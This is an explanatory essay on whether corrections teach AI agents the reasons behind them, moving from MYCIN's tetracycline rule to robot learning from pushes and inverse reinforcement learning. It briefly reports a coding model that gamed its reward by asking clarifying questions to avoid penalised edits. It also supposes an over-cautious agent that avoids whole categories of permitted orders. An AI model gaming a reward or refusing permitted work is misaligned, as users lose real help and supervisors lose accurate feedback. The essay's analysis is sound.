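# Whether human corrections teach AI agents the reasons behind decisions

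## What a correction says and what a reason adds

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in a series of steps, by using software tools or moving in the physical world. People steer agents partly by correcting them: a programmer rejects a change to some code, an editor rewrites a paragraph, a factory worker pushes a robot's arm onto another path. The agent can learn from such a correction that its output was wrong, and perhaps what the output should have been. It is a separate question whether the agent also learns why, well enough to decide a case its supervisor never saw. Researchers faced this question in the 1970s, when they began writing specialists' judgments into programs as rules.

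### A rule without its reason

One of those programs was MYCIN, which a Stanford group built to advise physicians on treating infections. It contained this rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, by the computer scientist William Clancey, explains the reasoning that the rule omits. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to calcium (called chelation), so it settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey drew the reasoning as a chain of five steps, of which the rule includes only the first and last: tetracycline in a youngster, chelation, discoloured teeth, an undesirable change in the body, and the advice not to prescribe the drug.

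Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was puzzling over this rule within months. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that he "knew what all the words meant" but not why the rule was correct. He gives the age in that paper as 7. That one-year difference would change the program's advice for children between the two ages, but it matters much less to a doctor who knows that the point is whether teeth are still forming.

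MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reproduces specialists' judgments, usually by applying if-then rules that its builders write by hand with the specialists' help. It worked backward from a goal. To find the organism causing a case of meningitis, it tried every rule that could identify one, checked each rule's conditions and asked the user for any missing facts. One rule applied when the meningitis was bacterial, the evidence was purely circumstantial and the patient was taking corticosteroids. MYCIN counted that combination as evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.4. People correct such a program by rewriting a rule, and the new wording then governs every case that matches it. They don't have to give a reason for the change, and MYCIN had no place to store one, which is also why its rules were poor material for teaching medical students.

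A doctor who knows the missing facts can tell when to break the rule. In Clancey's example, the infection might kill the child but the drug won't, so stained teeth are the lesser harm. She can also judge a drug that the rule's author never considered by checking whether it too binds calcium in growing teeth.

Doxycycline, a tetracycline that dates from 1967, is a real example. *Dental safety of short-term doxycycline use in children under 8 years*, a 2025 review, puts its calcium binding at 19%, compared with 39.5% for tetracycline. Yet the warning label that tetracyclines have carried since 1970 covers the whole class, according to the US public health agency, the CDC. This matters for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that kills more than a fifth of untreated patients and for which doxycycline is the best treatment. In a 2012 survey, 80% of US clinicians chose doxycycline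 for suspected cases in patients over 8, but only 35% chose it for younger children. Children under 10 account for less than 6% of cases but 22% of deaths. The CDC thinks that hesitation over the drug may contribute to those deaths, though the survey does not measure how much.

Dentists have since examined 58 children who had taken doxycycline before the age of 8 and 213 who had not, and found no staining in either group, The Medical Letter reports. CDC's *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever* now lists doxycycline as the first-line treatment at every age, and the American Academy of Pediatrics accepts courses of up to 21 days in children of any age. The benefits outweigh the risks less clearly for Lyme disease, because it seldom kills and other antibiotics treat it.

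Doxycycline's weaker calcium binding made it likely to stain teeth less, but somebody still had to examine children to find out. *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives* (Machuca-Portillo, Suárez-Marchena et al., 2026) pooled three studies with untreated comparison groups and found a difference in risk of 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 2.8. The reviewers rate the certainty of that evidence as low. Minocycline and tigecycline, two other newer drugs in the class, also bind calcium less strongly, but the reviewers consider the evidence on them insufficient. A doctor who knows the reason knows which question to ask about the next drug, but may still need evidence to answer it.

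### Reasons, scope and changed cases

Suppose an agent that drafts prescriptions proposes tetracycline for a six-year-old with a minor infection, and a paediatrician strikes it out. She has made a *correction*, a signal that an output or action should have been different, with or without a replacement or an explanation. The *operative reason* is the consideration that produced her judgment, perhaps that tetracycline would permanently stain the child's teeth and another drug would cure the infection just as well. The *stated reason* is the reason she gives when asked.

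The reason a person gives for a decision can differ from what led them to it. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or they produced rationalizations so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had taken. So a paediatrician might cite calcium and teeth when she was only following a rule she learned as a student. A stated reason can also be false and still useful. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, as a way to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, and that association holds even though biologists have discredited the account.

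A correction also has a *scope*, the cases the supervisor means it to cover, with its conditions and exceptions. If she only strikes out one prescription, she doesn't show whether she means this child, every child under 8, or every drug in the class. People easily drop exceptions when they shorten advice into rules. Machuca-Portillo and colleagues trace the tetracycline warning to 1963, when the US Food and Drug Administration advised against the drugs for young children unless the expected benefits clearly outweighed the risks. MYCIN's one-line version leaves out that exception.

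A *changed-case test* checks whether the agent picked up the reason or only the pattern. It uses a new case that looks like the corrected one but where the reason no longer holds, or one that looks different but where it still holds. Testing the agent on more six-year-olds with minor infections won't show which it learned, because the reason and the pattern both lead to the same prescription.

| New case | Following the rule's wording | Following the reason |
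|---|---|---|
| A six-year-old with a minor infection that other drugs would cure | Withhold tetracycline | Withhold tetracycline |
| A six-year-old with a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline would cure | Withhold it | Prescribe it and accept the stains |
| A six-year-old with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, where the drug is doxycycline | Withhold it, if the rule covers the class | Prescribe it |
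| A pregnant adult with a minor infection that other drugs would cure | No objection to tetracycline | Withhold it, because the child she carries is forming teeth |

Only the last three rows can distinguish the two kinds of learner. The fourth row, which is easy to forget, catches an agent that applies a correction too narrowly, while tests of over-caution catch one that applies it too widely. The 1963 warning named pregnant women, but MYCIN's age limit alone would still allow the drug for them.

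### The forms a correction takes

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts human feedback by intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe) and by whether it concerns a whole instance of behaviour or some feature of it. A correction generally conveys more of the supervisor's thinking when it instructs than when it evaluates, and most when it describes. In an example from *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a pupil writes 18 + 17 = 25, and a teacher can mark it incorrect, write in 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry.

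The simplest correction is a rejection, such as a thumbs-down, a cancelled action or a cross in the margin. It doesn't show which part was wrong or what would have been right. The absence of a rejection is also ambiguous. Metz and colleagues observe that a learner may treat silence as agreement, though the user may just have been too busy to press a button.

To give a preference, the supervisor picks the better of two outputs. This is the dominant form of feedback in training language models. The choice does not show which of the many differences between the outputs decided it, or whether the chosen output was any good. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) imagine a teacher who chooses one explanation of a scientific concept over another because its vocabulary suits her middle-school pupils. A system that records only her choice cannot distinguish her reason from a preference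 for short answers.

An edit supplies the replacement. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives a formal definition. Write ξ for a stretch of the agent's behaviour and Δξ for the change that the human makes to it. The change is a correction if

ξ + Δξ > ξ

where ">" means "is preferred to". Nothing in the formula stands for the reason. An editor who changes nine words in a paragraph may have cared about one of them and tidied the rest in passing, and she might have been just as happy with a different replacement. Some systems, such as the PRELUDE framework that *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes, try to infer a user's underlying preferences from edits like these. What a learner can infer in principle is a matter for theory.

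The same formula covers a physical push. When someone pushes a robot arm that is holding a cup, the robot registers a new path. The person may have wanted the cup further from the laptop, lower, or away from her face, and the same push is consistent with all three. A push is also harder to control than a typed edit, so part of the movement may be unintentional.

A comment identifies what is wrong. *Rationalize* (2026) gives the example "Your concept of X is too broad", which addresses the idea behind many related answers, something no edit to a single answer can do. In Metz and colleagues' running example of a household robot, the owner remarks that the mop has made the carpet wet. The remark identifies the fault but doesn't settle whether a wet bathroom mat would matter.

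An explanation gives the reason. If the same owner objects that the robot's handling of a duster could have damaged some delicate glasses, the robot has grounds to be careful around a vase and less careful around a cushion. But explanations still leave much unsaid. Dix and colleagues point out that people's explanations are often local. Someone who says "because they have a PhD" of one job candidate may cite industrial experience for the next, and listeners understand that neither is a complete criterion. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, so where to stop depends on what the listener already knows. Clancey notes that the explanation for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding.

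In all six forms, people correct outputs that look wrong, so an agent that reaches the right output for a bad reason usually gets no correction. Dix and colleagues list interfaces that let an expert accept a system's answer but reject its explanation, though they count these among the less common ones.

### How a language agent receives a correction

A present-day language agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files or run programs as well as write text. A user can correct it in conversation and include a full explanation. The correction is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The model itself does not change, so the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it.

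Stored memory is one way to save it. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, starts each session fresh but writes notes for itself, including a type called "feedback" for users' corrections and approaches they have confirmed. At the start of a session it loads the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of an index to these notes, and it opens the detailed files when it needs them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent treats the notes as context, and nothing enforces them. The documentation gives "always use pnpm, not npm" as an example of what a user might ask the agent to remember; both are tools for installing software packages. Like the tetracycline rule, that instruction is clear and comes without a reason. A note could include the reason too, if the user gave one and the agent wrote it down.

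Training changes the model itself by adjusting the numerical weights that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use people's judgments to estimate a *reward function*, a numerical score for behaviour, and then train the model to raise that score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a rapid form of this at the coding company Cursor, which turns users' responses into reward signals and can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. Users presumably wanted better edits, but the model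 was trained on a score, which it could protect by asking questions instead of editing.

### Access, expression and uptake

A supervisor's reason can guide an agent's later behaviour only if the supervisor knows it (*access*), the correction contains it (*expression*) and the agent's later decisions follow it (*uptake*). Clancey's physicians failed at access because they could not justify their own rules. A paediatrician who knows why she objects but only clicks "reject" fails at expression. Uptake can fail even after a good explanation. For example, Metz and colleagues mention a simple way to turn spoken or written feedback into a reward, in which a program classifies its sentiment as −1, 0 or +1. With this method, the robot would receive the complaint about the duster and the glasses only as a −1, without the reason.

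Each step requires different evidence. To study access, researchers compare what experts say about their judgments with what those judgments depend on, for instance by watching them work or by varying one feature of a case at a time. Interviews alone aren't enough because they yield only stated reasons. Evidence about expression comes from the corrections themselves, in edit logs, transcripts and the buttons that an interface offered. Only the agent's behavior on changed cases can show uptake, because repeating the reason back or thanking the user for it shows only that the agent can produce the sentence.

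If an expert sincerely gives a reason that was not what drove the decision, then the better the agent learns that reason, the more consistently it will err in cases where the stated and actual reasons lead to different decisions. A language model may also pass a changed-case test without having learned anything from the correction, since its training text probably covered tetracycline's effect on teeth. To test whether the stated reason made a difference, an experimenter needs a second agent that received the same correction without the reason. It also helps to choose a reason that no textbook contains, such as one hospital's trouble with one supplier.

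## What can be inferred from a correction in theory

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies, and a manager rejects five of its orders without giving a reason. All five were large orders of latex gloves from one supplier, Norvale. Norvale may deliver late, the orders may have been too big for her budget, or some of her staff may be allergic to latex. The agent can avoid a sixth order of the same kind without knowing which reason applies, but it has no good basis for deciding about a small order or about gloves from another supplier.

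### Corrections that fit several reasons

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would weigh these explanations. Write A and B for two candidate reasons, c for a correction, and P(c | A) for the probability of that correction if A is the manager's reason. Then

P(A | c) / P(B | c) = [P(c | A) / P(c | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how much more likely A seemed than B before the correction. The fraction in front of it, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the correction is under A than under B. If it is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many corrections of the same kind follow.

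Suppose the agent starts with a 40% probability that the manager's reason is late delivery, 30% that it is the budget and 20% that it is latex. The remaining 10% goes to the possibility that she has no consistent reason and strikes out half of all orders at random. If she does have a reason, she strikes out 90% of the orders it applies to, overlooking the rest, and mistakenly strikes out 10% of the others. After the five corrections, the agent tries a changed case, a small order of latex-free nitrile gloves from Norvale.

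| Candidate reason | At the start | After five corrections | If she also strikes out the changed order | If she approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale delivers late | 40% | 44% | 87% | 8% |
| The order is over budget | 30% | 33% | 7% | 55% |
| Staff are allergic to latex | 20% | 22% | 5% | 37% |
| No consistent reason | 10% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The five corrections teach the agent that the manager is very unlikely to be deciding at random. But late delivery was favored over the budget by 4 to 3 before the corrections and still is, and five hundred more orders of the same kind would not change that. The single changed order teaches the agent far more. If the manager approves it, the budget and latex remain at 3 to 2, and the agent needs another changed case to separate them, such as a small order of latex gloves from a different supplier.

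The manager could also state her reason. Suppose she would say "they deliver late" 80% of the time if that were her real reason, and 10% of the time otherwise, as a convenient excuse. After the five corrections, the remark would raise the probability that late delivery is her reason from 44% to 86%, about as much as the changed order did. A manager who doesn't know her own reasons well might say it 40% of the time when it was her real reason and 20% when it wasn't, in which case the remark would raise the probability only to 61%.

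### Learning from a push

Roboticists have developed a detailed formal model of correction. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm carrying a coffee mug to a table. Someone nearby sees that the mug would break if it fell from that height and pushes the arm down. Conventional controllers give way to such a push and then return to the original path, so the person has to keep pushing. In the paper's model, the robot treats the push as evidence about what the person wants.

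The robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features. A feature is something the robot can measure about its movement, such as the mug's height, its tilt or its distance from a laptop.

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … − λ‖u‖²

Each φ is a feature, and the matching θ is its weight. The last term subtracts the effort of the person's push u, so the robot does better when nobody has to push it. Only the person knows the weights, so in this model the robot learns what she wants by finding them.

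A push affects the arm at one moment, but the robot needs to know what the person wanted for the whole movement. It therefore bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path she had in mind. It adds up each feature along both paths and changes its weights by the difference:

new θ = old θ + α [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)]

Φ stands for the feature totals, and α sets how far one correction moves the weights. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

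Suppose both weights start at 0 and α is 0.1. The push lowers the mug's total height from 10 to 6 but also raises its total tilt from 2 to 3. The new weights are −0.4 for height and +0.1 for tilt. The robot will now keep the mug low, as the person wanted, but it will also slightly prefer to tip it, which she didn't want. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they assume that people mean to change one feature at a time, so the robot updates only the feature it estimates the person was most likely trying to change. Here that would leave the tilt weight at 0. If someone did want to change two features with one push, the robot would miss one of them.

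The update rule approximates Bayes' rule. Losey and colleagues start with a probability for every possible setting of the weights, and assume that people tend to choose pushes that lead to higher reward. Revising all those probabilities after each push would take too long while someone is holding the arm, so the robot keeps only its best single estimate, and a few further approximations give the rule above. A single estimate cannot show that two explanations fit a push equally well. If lowering the mug also moves it away from the person's face, the robot changes both weights and keeps no record that a change to either one alone would have explained the push.

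Learning weights lets the robot generalise. After a push away from one obstacle, it also keeps its distance from the next. But the person pushed the mug down because it might break, while the robot learned a weight on height, so it would carry a plastic cup just as low. Bajcsy and colleagues state that they assume the relevant features are given, so the designers have decided in advance which reasons the robot can learn.

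### When the true reason is not a candidate

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when designers leave out the feature that matters. In one example, a person pushes a robot's arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot can only learn about distance from the table. The pushes also change that distance, so the robot wrongly adjusts the weight on distance, and its path begins to oscillate. Tracking a probability for every setting of the weights wouldn't solve this, because Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the available settings, however badly they all fit.

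The remedy is to estimate a second quantity, β, for how well the robot's features explain what the person is doing. At β = 0 her behaviour looks random to the robot, and a high β means that she seems to be pursuing some combination of its features efficiently. For a push, the estimate is

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. If the squared size of the smallest sufficient push is 4, an actual push of 5 gives a β twenty times as high as a push of 24. Someone who wants the mug nearer the table pushes straight down and wastes little effort. When someone is trying to level the mug, most of the push does nothing that the robot can measure, and it looks like waste.

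The robot then scales down its update according to the probability that its features explain the push. It could also stop and ask the person what she meant. Either way it avoids learning something false, but, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, it still learns nothing about tilt.

They also point out a more basic limit. A robot can mistake a missing reason for slight noise if one of its existing features explains the person's behaviour fairly well, which is more likely the more features it has. The hospital agent could easily make this mistake if the manager's real objection is that Norvale's gloves tear and the agent has no notion of quality. Late delivery would explain all five rejections, so the agent would have no sign in the record that a reason is missing. It would then avoid buying Norvale's paper towels, which the manager doesn't object to.

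Even when a feature is on the robot's list, the robot may not learn how much it matters to a person who was not thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee. She concentrates on keeping it upright, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have had too much else to attend to. Their model multiplies how much she cares about each feature by how much attention she pays to it, and her behaviour depends only on the product. If the product is zero, more demonstrations like these cannot show whether she doesn't care or wasn't paying attention. Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks her to demonstrate again with those in mind.

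### What the identifiability results prove

A reward function is identifiable if enough data would single it out from all the others. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually on the assumption that she acts in the best way for her own rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given pattern of behaviour. With a finite number of states, a reward function R fits if

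(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed behaviour, and P_a contains those under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The condition means that the person would not gain in any state by doing something else once and then returning to her usual behaviour. A reward of zero in every state meets this condition, because all behaviours then earn the same reward. Infinitely many other reward functions may meet it too.

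Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it doesn't matter whether prices are in dollars or cents. The ambiguity matters when reward functions lead to the same choices in the environment the learner has seen but to different choices in another. Watching the person in a second environment can remove this ambiguity, for the same reason that the changed order helped the hospital agent.

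*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) turned this into a model that resembles everyday correction. An agent handles a series of tasks for one person. Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car, but the person also has lasting preferences that the agent doesn't know, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The agent proposes a way of doing each task. If the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows the agent what she would have done.

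No single task can identify a person's preferences, but an agent that can design the tasks can find them quickly by binary search. In each task, it attaches a known bonus or penalty to being in a state and observes whether the person stays or leaves, which halves the range of values she could place on that state. It can do this for all states at once, so about ten tasks are enough to find every value to within a thousandth on a scale from −1 to 1.

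The agent usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues show that even if an adversary picks them, the number of corrections cannot exceed a constant multiple of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is how far the agent's behaviour can fall short of the best before it counts as a mistake. If the tasks are all alike, the agent learns little but also makes few mistakes, and if a task is unfamiliar, the agent may make a mistake and learn from the correction. An agent can therefore stop needing corrections without having identified the person's preferences. The bound is the most encouraging of the formal results, but it assumes that the person always demonstrates the best behaviour and that their preferences depend only on features the agent already has.

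An observer can still infer a person's reward function if that person sometimes chooses the worse option. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, according to a specific formula. Observing her in two sufficiently different environments is then enough to recover her reward function, except for a constant.

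*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines when the remaining ambiguity does harm. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the learner wants to work out, such as the best behaviour. The data are good enough if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. For most kinds of data this holds as long as the learner acts in the environment it learned from.

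A reward function that fits all the data can still fail badly when the environment changes. For example, a robot might carry a full mug across a rug and spill it one time in ten. One owner hates spills and scores each one at −10 points. Another dislikes having the robot on the rug and scores every crossing at −1. A crossing averages −1 point for both owners, so both would choose the same routes for the robot, however long it watched them. If the mugs are later fuller and the robot spills half the time, a crossing averages −5 for the first owner and still −1 for the second, but the robot has no data that distinguishes the two owners. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances of different outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits all the earlier data perfectly can have any average value. The result covers demonstrations and many other kinds of data, but it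 depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome.

Comparisons between particular outcomes would separate the two owners, since the first would prefer a dry crossing to a wet one and the second wouldn't care. The learner can infer more from comparisons when people sometimes make mistakes in them. Someone who picks the worse option 45% of the time probably sees little difference between the two, while someone who does so 1% of the time probably sees a large one. The learner can use this only if it has the right model of people's mistakes, and in practice it won't have exactly the right model or unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, except perhaps in very narrow domains, nobody can realistically eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors in such models.

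Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a deeper problem by dropping the assumption that people pursue their goals well. Behaviour then depends on two unknowns, what a person wants and how she turns wants into actions. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person acts on it. The manager who strikes out Norvale's orders may want punctual deliveries and choose the best way to get them, or she may want late deliveries and choose the worst way to get them. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible case, so changing the case cannot show which is true.

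Preferring the simpler account doesn't help. The backwards account differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. An empty account, in which she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, is among the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any reasonable measure of simplicity. They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the empty one, and support this with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are.

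The proof shows that a learner cannot work out what people want from behaviour alone, without assumptions about the mistakes people make. Hearing people's reasons does not remove the need for assumptions, because speaking is also behaviour, and a listener has to assume that people usually mean what they say. The proof does not make the task impossible. People constantly judge what others want and often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A machine with similar assumptions could make similar judgments.

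A reward function also differs from a reason because it represents only what someone values. The paediatrician who struck out tetracycline valued a child's unstained teeth, but she also believed that the drug binds to calcium in them. An agent could have her values exactly right and still prescribe the wrong drug because it didn't know the chemistry.

### What the choice of a correction reveals

The models so far mostly leave out why a supervisor corrects one case and not another. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) addresses this question for teaching. In its model, a teacher favours the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right conclusion, and the learner takes this into account.

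Suppose the paediatrician corrects a tetracycline prescription for a seven-year-old. The agent considers two rules equally likely, one against the drug for children under 8 and one against it for all children under 13. What the agent should conclude from the correction depends on how the case came up.

- If the seven-year-old was simply the next patient, both rules predict the correction and the odds stay even.
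- If she picked at random from all the ages her rule covers, the odds become 13 to 8 for the narrower rule, because the wider one would have produced a seven-year-old less often.
- If she was teaching, the odds become 18 to 8, because with the wider rule in mind she would have leaned towards a child between 8 and 12.

After three such corrections, each chosen independently and all for children under 8, the odds would be even in the first situation, about 4 to 1 in the second and about 11 to 1 in the third. So teaching can convey scope that the corrections alone would not. But most people who correct an agent want to get their work done, and they can only correct the mistakes it makes. An agent that wrongly assumed it was being taught would put the odds at about 11 to 1 when they should be even.

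Silence can also be informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which may include leaving the robot alone. In its model, people are more likely to choose options that lead to better behaviour. Suppose the hospital agent places a large order of nitrile gloves with another supplier, and the manager lets it through. If she reads every order, her silence makes the budget explanation nine times less likely relative to late delivery. If she reads only half of them, the factor is about 1.7. An agent that doesn't know how closely she is watching can't tell how much to infer from her silence.

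The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume that a robot's behaviour looks worse and worse to a person just before she steps in, or that it looks better for a while and then worse. Either assumption yields many comparisons between earlier and later moments. In data from 120 people, these comparisons helped predict interventions, but the corrected movements were a better guide to people's goals.

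### What the learner already knows

Corrections that fit two possible reasons equally well don't change a learner's prior odds between them, however many it receives. A learner with no idea what people usually care about therefore can't tell from these corrections which reason is right. But a learner that already considers the right reason much more likely may need only one correction, and can then decide cases with changed details that its supervisor never saw.

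MYCIN contained no hypotheses about why anyone would change a rule. A language model has probably already learned that tetracycline can discolour children's teeth, so a paediatrician who strikes out a prescription for it may only have to prompt the model to use that connection. The same background knowledge can supply missing features. For example, a model trained on text about gloves can take into account that they might tear.

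Merker and colleagues build this kind of knowledge into their robot. A language model estimates which features people are likely to care about in a given task, and the robot initially gives those features a higher probability. This also keeps it from asking about features that vary only because they don't matter to anyone. Text written by people may be a source of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but their proof doesn't guarantee that a model would learn the right ones.

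Background knowledge is least useful for local facts, such as Norvale's delivery record, and it can mislead. Suppose the agent starts at 100 to 1 in favour of the budget over late delivery as the reason, because the rejected orders it has read about were mostly too expensive. Even if the manager struck out hundreds of large Norvale orders, the odds would still be 100 to 1. Each small Norvale order the manager strikes out divides the odds by nine, so they fall to about 11 to 1 after the first and roughly even after the second. Only the third puts late delivery ahead, by about 7 to 1.

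An agent that wrongly thinks the budget was the reason will keep placing small orders with Norvale, and the manager's further corrections will help reveal the mistake. A more cautious agent might respond to the first five corrections by avoiding Norvale, large orders and latex altogether. The manager would then have nothing left to correct, so the agent would never find out which of the three she minded.

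## Expert systems that held rules without their reasons

MYCIN started with no background knowledge. For it to connect alcoholism with a particular kind of meningitis, someone had to learn of the link from a physician and write it down. The Stanford group had met the same problem with DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Its first version had the atomic weights of a few common elements written into the code, which a programmer had to edit whenever another element turned up. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the group's 1984 book about MYCIN, describes putting specialist knowledge into the program as an obvious bottleneck.

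Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's founders, made the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" a standard phrase. He argued that the performance of expert systems depends mainly on their specialist knowledge and much less on their method of reasoning. The slow work of getting that knowledge from people therefore held back the rest of their development.

### How a rule base grew

The people who did this work called themselves knowledge engineers. For MYCIN, a physician told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes and reran old cases to see whether any now came out wrong. If some did, the two discussed them and started again. Otherwise, the physician tried new cases until another mistake appeared, and they repeated the process. After four years, MYCIN had about 450 rules (Clancey, 1979, *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*).

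The engineer knew much less medicine than the physician, and specialists often speak to novices in terms too loose for solving hard cases. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the hardest part came at the start, when the specialist had to decide which concepts the program needed. Contrary to the team's assumption, some physicians also needed to see similar rules when writing a new one, mostly because they couldn't otherwise say how strong the new evidence was. A strength of 0.4 is hard to judge on its own, but a physician can say that one sign is better evidence than a second and worse than a third.

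Engineers and physicians presumably talked about reasons all the time in these discussions. Only the rules went into the program.

### Correcting MYCIN with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis, a member of the group, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS so that a specialist could correct MYCIN without an engineer in between. It is the closest early precedent for correcting an AI agent. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) observes that "What should I know about the patient?" is very hard to answer. It is much easier for an expert to look at a case the program got wrong, with all the facts and rules it used, and say what they know that would have prevented the mistake. Davis hoped that experts would then state rules that nobody had put into words before.

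His example, from December 1975, concerns a patient with bacteria in the blood. MYCIN listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely organisms. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a kind of *Proteus* were missing.

1. TEIRESIAS began with the organism that didn't belong and displayed the rule behind it, Rule 184. This rule takes certain laboratory findings as weak evidence of *Pseudomonas*, provided that the organism's category is unknown.
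2. The expert accepted the rule but answered that it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have known the category. The organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have established this category and marked the condition that had blocked each of them. The expert judged that both were correct and that neither fitted the case, so a rule must be missing.
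4. The expert typed one in English. If the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the sample came from a normally sterile site, that is evidence for the category, with a strength of 0.8. TEIRESIAS misread these two conditions as four, and the expert repaired them in an editor.
5. TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with existing ones. Similar rules usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so it proposed a third condition, that the organism had entered through the gut. The expert agreed.
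6. TEIRESIAS ran the case again. All three errors had gone, because knowing the category blocked Rule 184 and also allowed another rule to identify the two missing organisms.

The fifth step narrowed the scope of the correction, and nobody gave a medical reason for it. TEIRESIAS proposed the extra condition because of a statistical pattern among the rules, and it specified the gut because this patient's infection had started there. Davis acknowledges that the right condition might be wider. The expert agreed by typing "y", which doesn't show whether the expert had good grounds for agreeing or had only noticed that the condition was true of this patient.

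TEIRESIAS did ask for a reason before it stored the rule. Over the years, MYCIN's specialists had sometimes looked in astonishment at an old rule and wondered why anyone had added it, so Davis made the explanation compulsory. The answer on file for the new rule, Rule 383, is that the system had failed to conclude the category, which let Rule 184 reach the wrong identity. The file also gives the author, the date and the patient whose case prompted the change. (A later method, ripple-down rules, makes much more of such stored cases.)

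The reason Davis gives in the comment concerns the fault in the program. It doesn't explain why an infection that entered through the gut points to this family of bacteria, which a doctor would need to know to judge an unusual patient. MYCIN couldn't have used a medical explanation even if Davis had typed one, because the comment was text for people to read.

The session was also staged. Davis created the error by deleting a working rule, and the file lists him as the expert who corrected it. He chose the example to show many features at once, and he notes that adding one rule at a time suits a nearly finished system better than a new one. *Knowledge Engineering* calls TEIRESIAS a highly successful experiment but adds that the infectious-disease specialists never routinely used the whole program. Rerunning the same patient's case showed that the error was gone, and rerunning old cases could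 show whether a new rule had caused errors elsewhere, but neither was a deliberate changed-case test.

### Teaching students from the rules

Users of MYCIN could also ask for explanations. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints an example in which the program asks whether an infection began in hospital and the user types WHY. MYCIN displays the rule that needs the answer and, after a second WHY, the rule that needs the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW after a fact brought up the rules that had established it, or the words "You said so". These answers drew only on the rules and the facts of the case, so a user could find out which rule MYCIN was applying but not why that rule was true.

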